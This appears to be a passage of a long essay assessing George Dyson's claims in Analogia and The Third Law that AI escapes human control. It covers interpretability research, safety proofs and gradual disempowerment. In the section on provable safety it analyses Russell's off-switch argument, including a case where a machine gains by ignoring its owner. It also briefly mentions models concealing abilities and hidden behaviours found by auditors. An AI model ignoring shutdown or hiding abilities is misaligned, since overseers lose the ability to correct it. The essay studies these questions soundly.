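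Dyson's thesis would be stronger if he took their advice. If "analog" means only "organised without a separate program", digital parts can form an analog whole, noise is no objection, and the thesis does not need the continuum. A trained neural network more or less qualifies, even on a digital computer, because an engineer cannot simply find the line responsible for an unwanted behaviour and correct it. The fit is imperfect because the network's weights are in a file that the engineer can copy, retrain or delete, which nobody can do with a brain.

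This version, however, cannot explain Dyson's claim in *The Third Law* that analog is back "and its nature is to assume control". The differential analyzer had no separate program, and neither does an old-fashioned thermostat, yet a person decides what each of them does. Whether a system escapes control must depend on something else, perhaps its size or its ability to learn, and digital machines can have those properties too.

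### Neural networks in silicon

In *The Third Law*, Dyson also expects drone warfare, self-driving vehicles and mobile phones to drive the development of neuromorphic chips, which are modelled on nervous systems. These chips would physically be neural networks, whereas ordinary computers only simulate them. Hillis was sympathetic, as he thought engineers had overdone digital technology and that analog circuits might well be the better way to improve performance next, but he insisted that this was a point about engineering.

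Such chips exist, but they have not replaced digital ones. IBM researchers described an analog chip in *Nature* in 2023 that stores weights as the electrical conductance of 35 million memory cells. A voltage across a cell produces a current proportional to the weight, so the cell multiplies the voltage by the weight, and the currents add up where the wires meet. Five of these chips together ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights almost as accurately as software. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, nearly 4,000 times as many.

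The largest neuromorphic machines are not necessarily analog either. Hala Point, which Intel announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons that send each other pulses, but it is built from digital circuits. It fits Dyson's description of analog only if the criterion is how a machine is organised rather than whether it uses continuous quantities.

The case for analog chips is their efficiency. In 2025 the American company EnCharge AI announced one for laptops, rated at more than 200 trillion operations a second on 8.25 watts. Nvidia's B200, a digital chip for data centres from about the same time, is rated at roughly 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second on 1,000 watts. If these peak figures are comparable, the analog chip does about five times as much work per watt. But matching one B200 would take more than twenty of them, and the leading AI models still run on digital chips.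 Analog chips also have to convert their signals to digital form and back, which uses up part of the energy they save. Dyson was right that hardware would move towards neural networks, but so far most of it has done so by performing digital arithmetic in bulk.

### The book

A year after the Edge discussion, Dyson published *Analogia* (2020). Its American subtitle is *The Emergence of Technology Beyond Programmable Control*. The British subtitle, in Penguin's *Analogia*, is *The Entangled Destinies of Nature, Human Beings and Machines*, which gives a better idea of the contents. The opening chapter, online as Macmillan's *The Leibniz Archipelago*, begins in July 1716, when the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz proposed three projects to Peter the Great of Russia: an expedition to find out whether Asia and America were joined, an academy of sciences, and a scheme to settle questions of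 morality and metaphysics by computing with binary numbers. Peter took up the first two.

Later chapters describe how the Russians went to Alaska and how the US Army used a network of signalling mirrors to hunt the last free Apaches in the south-west. Dyson counts the mirrors as North America's first large high-speed digital network. He also writes about vacuum tubes, his father's plan for a spaceship driven by nuclear explosions, his own three years in a tree house, and kayak building.

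Dyson organises this material loosely into four epochs. In the preindustrial epoch, people made tools by hand and nature was in control. In the industrial epoch, machines made other machines, and nature began to fall under mechanical control. In the third, digital codes copied themselves. In the fourth, which is now beginning, Dyson describes machines and nature as taking each other's side, with people "still in the loop but no longer in control". He thinks people who blame "the algorithm" for this are mistaken, because there is no longer an identifiable algorithm in charge. He gives no test for when one epoch ends and the next begins, so the scheme does not support his prediction.

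The last chapter is called "Continuum hypothesis", so Dyson kept the analogy after the meeting. His preview of the chapter compares the hypothesis to the vision of Wovoka, a Paiute prophet whose followers in 1890 expected their dead warriors and old ways of life to return. The hypothesis, he writes, conveys "an analogous prophecy", that analog computation will go beyond algorithms and "reassert control". Kirkus Reviews' *Analogia* quotes a sentence in which "the ghosts of the continuum" come back in spring, when the grass is eight inches high. It is a fine image, but Wovoka's warriors did not return, and a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets implies nothing about what machines will do.

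Dyson also gives "analog" another meaning. He writes in the opening chapter that a digital computer does one thing at a time, while in an analog computer everything happens at once. But that is the difference between serial and parallel computing, and the digital chips that run neural networks perform thousands of operations simultaneously.

### What the reviewers made of it

Reviewers liked the book but were less convinced by its argument. The journalist Tom Chivers (2020), in *Where will our inventions lead?*, called it compelling and oddly beautiful, and thought the chapters on Dyson's youth wonderful. But he felt the parts never joined up, leaving "a series of introductions to some great work that never arrives", and he found the conclusion that servers have become masters too pat. *Analogia*, the review in Publishers Weekly, praised the writing but found little evidence for the predictions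 beyond a brief sketch of how complex networks develop a logic of their own, with an early air-defence system as the example.

Kirkus Reviews gave the book a starred review and called it "pleasingly eccentric". In The Marginalian's *Trees, Whales, and Our Digital Future* (2021), Maria Popova counts it among the few books she wishes she had written. Her review is mostly long quotations and reflections on whales, trees and time, and she accepts Dyson's account of computing without testing it. Booklist's review, reprinted on the library catalogue page ICPL's *Analogia*, probably describes the book best, as "less a scientific argument" than an attempt to make peace with the smallness of humanity.

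The reviewers disagreed on whether Dyson is issuing a warning. Publishers Weekly describes artificial intelligence and nature as joining forces against people. Kirkus Reviews expects people, machines and nature to share intelligence, if the machines tolerate people. The Shepherd Express, a Milwaukee paper, thinks Dyson may welcome the change. All three readings are consistent with his text. He compares the fourth epoch to the first, when people lived among spirits they neither understood nor controlled, and he recommends looking back to that time in order to adjust.

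Much of the book's argument about computing comes from the essays, with the hedges removed. In *The Third Law*, the traffic map "starts to control" traffic though no one "seems to be" in control. In the book, as quoted by The Marginalian, the map controls the traffic and no one is in control. Dyson had no new evidence about traffic to justify the change.

He does add an argument about advertising, which *Welcome to Analogia Chapter 7*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes. Samuel Butler left notes for a sequel to *Erewhon* in which automata serve chiefly for advertising, and natural selection preserves whichever variations advertise best. Dyson sees the same process in AdWords, Google's system for selling advertisements. People click because they want more stimulation, and each click brings the computers more work. Presumably the money matters too, since programs that attract more clicks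 earn more, and their owners then give them more machines to run on. Dyson concludes that people have set loose "an evolutionary system that rewards machines" for learning to control what people feel and think.

The 2019 essays had no such mechanism. Selection could explain how a system gains influence over people without anyone planning it. None of the objections raised at the Edge meeting apply to it, because it works just as well on digital programs as on analog ones. It also gives the companies a role again, because they choose what to select for, much as a breeder chooses to breed for speed without designing the racehorse. A company that rewards its software for clicks could reward it for something else, if it could do without the clicks.

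## The third law and AI risk, 2019 to 2026

A company that rewards its software for clicks need not know why one version attracts more of them. Dyson had already made a similar point about AI in *The Third Law*, which also appeared in *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection of 25 essays that the literary agent John Brockman edited. Near the end of the essay, Dyson gives three laws of artificial intelligence:

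1. Any effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls.
2. A complex system is, by definition, its own simplest description.
3. Any system simple enough to understand is too simple to behave intelligently, and any system complicated enough to behave intelligently is too complicated to understand.

Dyson credits the first law to W. Ross Ashby and the second to John von Neumann, though both claimed less than he attributes to them. He gives no source for the third. If all three hold, people have little hope of controlling an intelligent machine, because the controls would have to be as complex as the machine, and people could neither simplify the machine nor understand it.

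### What Ashby and von Neumann claimed

Ashby's law limits how well a regulator can keep an outcome steady against disturbances. Suppose there are eight possible disturbances and the regulator has four possible responses. Suppose also that under any single response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each outcome can then come from at most four disturbances, one for each response, so the eight disturbances lead to at least two different outcomes, however well the regulator chooses.

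*The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page on cybernetics, gives the general rule:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V stands for variety, which can be measured in bits as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities. D is the set of disturbances, R the responses and E the outcomes. K is buffering, the variety that something passive, such as insulation, absorbs before the regulator has to act. In the example, 3 − 2 − 0 leaves 1 bit, or two outcomes. If insulation absorbed one bit of the disturbance, four responses could be enough to hold a single outcome.

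Ashby's law therefore concerns the number of responses a regulator has, and does not require the regulator to be as complex as the thing it regulates. A thermostat that can only switch the heating on or off keeps a room's temperature within a degree or two, even though the air contains more molecules than anyone could track, because the thermostat doesn't need to control individual molecules. In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant argued that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. That is closer to Dyson's wording, but a model can be much simpler than the system it represents.

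The correct version still partly supports Dyson. A search engine's operator with a few settings cannot choose the position of each of a billion pages, because the settings have too little variety. But the operator can choose broader outcomes, such as whether spam sites rank highly.

The second law comes from a talk von Neumann gave in 1948, published as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proved that a network of idealised neurons can carry out any behaviour that someone can describe completely in words. Von Neumann wondered whether such a description would always be worth having. It is easy to describe how an eye might recognise a triangle with straight sides. But people also recognise triangles whose sides are curved, broken or indicated only by shading, and each case makes the description longer. Triangles are only a tiny part of what people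 can recognise. He thought it "perfectly possible" that the simplest way to say what makes two sights alike is to describe the connections of the visual brain.

Dyson turns this possibility into the defining characteristic of complex systems. Von Neumann, however, was discussing one very hard case, and he added that he still believed a new logical theory was needed to understand complicated automata.

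The following year, in lectures at the University of Illinois, von Neumann said that one of Kurt Gödel's theorems supported the idea, though he admitted to "twisting a logical theorem a little". Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures for von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), could not work out which theorem he meant. The closest match seemed to imply the opposite, since it showed that moving to a richer logical system can make proofs shorter. Burks wrote to Gödel, who could only guess that von Neumann had in mind the theorem that a language cannot define truth for its own sentences. A description of what a mechanism does may therefore need more abstract terms than a description of the mechanism itself. Gödel added that this implies nothing about how many symbols are needed, and that describing what the mechanism does might well take fewer symbols than describing the mechanism.

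Gödel then suggested a better example, the universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other digital computer. Its design is short, but a complete description of its behaviour would have to list every case, because Turing had proved that no procedure can predict, for every program, whether the machine will ever stop. This is the best support for the second law, and it concerns a digital machine. People can still understand particular programs, and programmers often prove that one will stop, even though no single method works for all programs.

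### The third law and its loophole

The third law states one claim in two ways. "If people can understand it, it isn't intelligent" and "if it's intelligent, people can't understand it" are logically equivalent, so one system that was both intelligent and understandable would refute both. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, might qualify, since its engineers wrote its rules for searching and judging positions. A defender of the law could reply that Deep Blue was not really intelligent. But if understanding a machine is enough to rule out its being intelligent, the law is true by definition and gives no information about machines.

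Dyson gives no argument for the law. Four months later, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argued for a similar conclusion in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He imagines a neural network that decides on mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that includes all hundred facts and every weight is accurate but useless, because it just copies the network. Mentioning only the two most important facts would be more useful, but it would be inaccurate because the other 98 also counted.

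He supports this with a result about compression. Three bits can form eight strings, but only seven strings are shorter (four of two bits, two of one bit, and the empty string). This means no method can shorten all eight without giving two of them the same abbreviation. The same is true at any length, so some decisions have no explanation that is both complete and shorter than the model itself.

The result is correct, but it shows only that some strings cannot be shortened, not whether trained networks are among them. Yampolskiy also requires an explanation to be 100% accurate. That standard is too strict, because nobody could claim to understand a bicycle without describing every scratch on its frame.

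Scientists usually settle for less than a complete understanding. The physicist Surya Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, notes that condensed matter physics explains properties such as the wetness of water, which appear only when many molecules interact. He hopes to do something similar for neural networks. He also describes scaling laws, which predict how much a network will improve as it gets more data, computing power or weights. Researchers used these laws to plan very large investments before anyone could explain the laws theoretically. So people can predict some things about a system without understanding it, and they may be able to correct a fault while understanding only the part that causes it.

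Dyson's argument is stronger when he turns to what he calls the loophole in the third law, that people can build something without understanding it. He thinks the law gives false comfort to those who believe machines cannot become superhuman until someone understands intelligence. AI has supported his argument. Ganguli writes that AI is about to transform society, "yet we hardly understand how it works".

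This was hardly a prediction in 2019, when researchers already called trained neural networks black boxes. It also doesn't depend on analog computing, since those networks run on digital chips. Dyson writes that the debate about autonomous machines has stayed too closely tied to digital computers, but the loophole has always applied to digital computers too.

### What researchers can read inside a network

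How much people can understand of a trained network is partly an empirical question, and the answer changed in the autumn of 2026. For years, most researchers thought that individual neurons were close to unreadable. A famous neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. If so, researchers would have to untangle those concepts before they could study the network directly.

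In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire who had helped develop this view, argued that it was largely wrong. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he blames the confusing neurons in Inception v1 on flaws in the network's design and on weak tools. After he retrained it with ordinary design improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He calls it the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, he concluded that the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

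Cammarata found something similar in language models. In the open model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues treated each neuron's positive and negative signals separately and estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and the researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Many of the odd combinations that remain developed in steps. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

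Researchers at Anthropic approached the same problem by looking instead at what each neuron adds to a model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, when the model is asked about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel. Facts are harder to locate. Making a model get one wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact.

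None of this refutes the third law, because someone can know what every neuron does and still not know what the network will do. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Model size is also a problem. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, describes neurons as sparse and predictable. Keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the relevant parts of one model raised its prediction error by just 2.9%. But when inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same error limit to 23 open models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number.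 From the smallest model to the largest in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number of neurons needed for each word or word fragment rose about twentyfold.

That fits a weaker third law, in which more capable systems take more work to understand, but it does not show that understanding them is impossible. Partial understanding is already useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to detect harmful text and to steer a model's behaviour. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose, and they steered about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model. Tests using the neurons showed that most of the methods tested for making a model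 forget dangerous knowledge had apparently hidden it rather than removed it, so anyone who trusted those methods would have wrongly believed that the model was corrected.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how networks work, but now concentrates on research that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. The change could be read as some support for Dyson's thesis, but the team has not concluded that full understanding is impossible, only that safety research cannot wait for it.

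### What a safety proof would cover

Dyson concludes from the loophole that "Provably 'good' AI is a myth" and that people's relationship with true AI will always be a matter of faith. This does not follow from the third law, even if the law is true, because people can prove something about a system without understanding it.

For example, a very small network might take two numbers, x and y, each between 0 and 1. One unit outputs x − y if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A second unit does the same with y − x, and the network adds the two results. Each unit outputs at most 1, so the total cannot exceed 2. Considering two cases lowers that limit to 1. If x is at least as large as y, the second unit outputs 0, and if y is larger, the first one does. The lower limit holds for all of the infinitely many possible inputs, and a computer can check the two cases without knowing what the network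 is for.

Proving how a network will behave is difficult because each unit can be on or off, so 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published a method that avoids checking most of them, and used it on networks of 300 units designed to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. They proved, for example, that one network always recommends a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, within specified ranges. The proof assumes that the sensors report the other aircraft's position correctly. A similar proof for a language model would be harder because the model has billions of weights and "good" is much harder to define than a right turn.

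Another approach is to verify what the AI produces instead of the AI itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether a proposed action meets the specification in that model. Yampolskiy gives the simple example of a chess program that justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. Anyone patient enough can check the line without understanding how the program found the move. But power grids and hospitals don't have complete rules as chess does, so a model of them may leave something out, and the proof would not cover it.

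A third kind of proof is about incentives. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also contributed to *Possible Minds*, has argued for AI that is "provably beneficial" because it is uncertain about what people want. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to a machine's owner, and the machine can't tell which. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the owner knows which it is and can switch the machine off, waiting for the owner's decision is worth 5, because the owner will prevent the bad outcome. A machine whose goal is to benefit its owner therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone. But if the owner makes the wrong choice with probability p, waiting is worth 5 − 9p, and when p is above 4/9 the machine does better by ignoring the owner. The proof also assumes that the machine already has the right goal, which is the hardest thing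 to ensure in a trained network.

Dyson is therefore right, so far, if he means that nobody can prove a general-purpose AI good, but not if he means that nobody can prove anything about an AI's behaviour. At the end of 2026, Anthropic was not relying on proofs. Lindsey's update describes monitoring models for misbehaviour, including attacks on real computer systems, and investigating it afterwards. Trust without proof can still rest on evidence. People trust bridges and medicines because of tests, inspections and past failures, and most of what anyone knows about the safety of AI is evidence of this kind.

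### Digital machines that share, and societies that stop needing people

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, nearly reverses Dyson's view of which machines to fear. Hinton has argued since 2023 that digital intelligence may be the more dangerous kind because it can be copied exactly. A thousand copies of a network can each learn from different data and then average their weight changes, so every copy benefits from what the others learned. Brains cannot do this because each brain's connections suit only that brain. Analog hardware would have the same problem if each chip learned to exploit its own quirks. Hinton calls this mortal computation because the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails.

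Ganguli estimates that a person would need about 240,000 years to read everything that a large language model reads in training. Ten thousand copies of a model, reading at a human pace and pooling what they learned, would need 24 years, and computers read much faster than people. Ganguli also sees an advantage in analog machines. A brain runs on 20 watts, while training a language model can take tens of megawatts, and he thinks the choice of digital computation may be to blame. If he and Hinton are both right, analog AI would use less power but spread what it learns more slowly.

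Copying also makes a digital system easier to control in some ways, because researchers can test one copy and keep another as a backup. Still, Hinton gives a specific reason to think that digital machines could overtake people, whereas Dyson fears analog machines because nature uses analog systems for control.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is closer to Dyson's picture of a world where nobody is in charge. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. If AI does these things more cheaply, those institutions have less reason to serve people, even if no AI system tries to seize power. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies, for instance, depends less on its citizens' consent. Companies and countries that keep people in these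 roles may fall behind those that replace them.

This account supplies the step that Dyson leaves out of *Childhood's End*. People would lose influence because others stop needing them, and they might not take it back because anyone who tries would fall behind competitors. The account also describes a loss that people could still prevent, while Dyson writes as though much of it has already happened.

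Writers on AI risk share some of Dyson's sources, so such a resemblance is not evidence that he influenced them. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, has a category for harms where no single institution is mainly responsible for the technology. Its short history of the subject begins with Samuel Butler and includes Norbert Wiener, but does not mention Dyson. Direct replies to him from AI safety researchers are hard to find. The scientists at the 2019 Edge meeting answered him in person, but they mostly discussed analog computing rather than his claims about risk.

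### Faith, suspicion and helpful machines

One exception at that meeting was the art historian Caroline Jones. Dyson had ended his talk by saying that "faith is better than proof", after describing a game-theoretic argument that God, if there is one, does better by staying hidden. He thought the same might be true of an intelligent machine. Jones asked whether he was telling people to have faith in the "self-organizing benignity of AI". Dyson said no, he meant only that he was willing to believe without proof that real AI exists. Jones called this faith without worship, and Dyson agreed. He added that he was more suspicious than Wiener, who, by Dyson's account, worried about handing the technology to corporations.

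His answer makes *The Third Law*'s sentence about faith harder to interpret, because there faith replaces proof that an AI is good, while at the meeting it replaced proof that an AI exists. Someone can easily have faith that an AI exists without having faith that it is good, and Dyson apparently does. His hidden machine is also easier to discover than he suggests, at least if it is a trained network, because researchers can now examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers. Their tools might still miss a concealed ability.

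Dyson later worried less about catastrophe than about "Good AI" that works too well, according to *George Dyson: The Canoe and the Code*, a profile by the photographer Christopher Michel, who visited him in Bellingham, Washington, one April. Dyson thinks people might gradually hand over their judgement, critical thinking and even curiosity to systems designed to serve them, and lose the ability to reason for themselves. The profile is undated but mentions a book reprinted in 2020, so it dates from that year or later.

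This worry does not depend on the three laws or on analog computing. It applies even to a digital machine that its owners understand and can switch off. A proof that the machine's answers were always correct would not help, and might make matters worse, because people would have even less reason to think for themselves.
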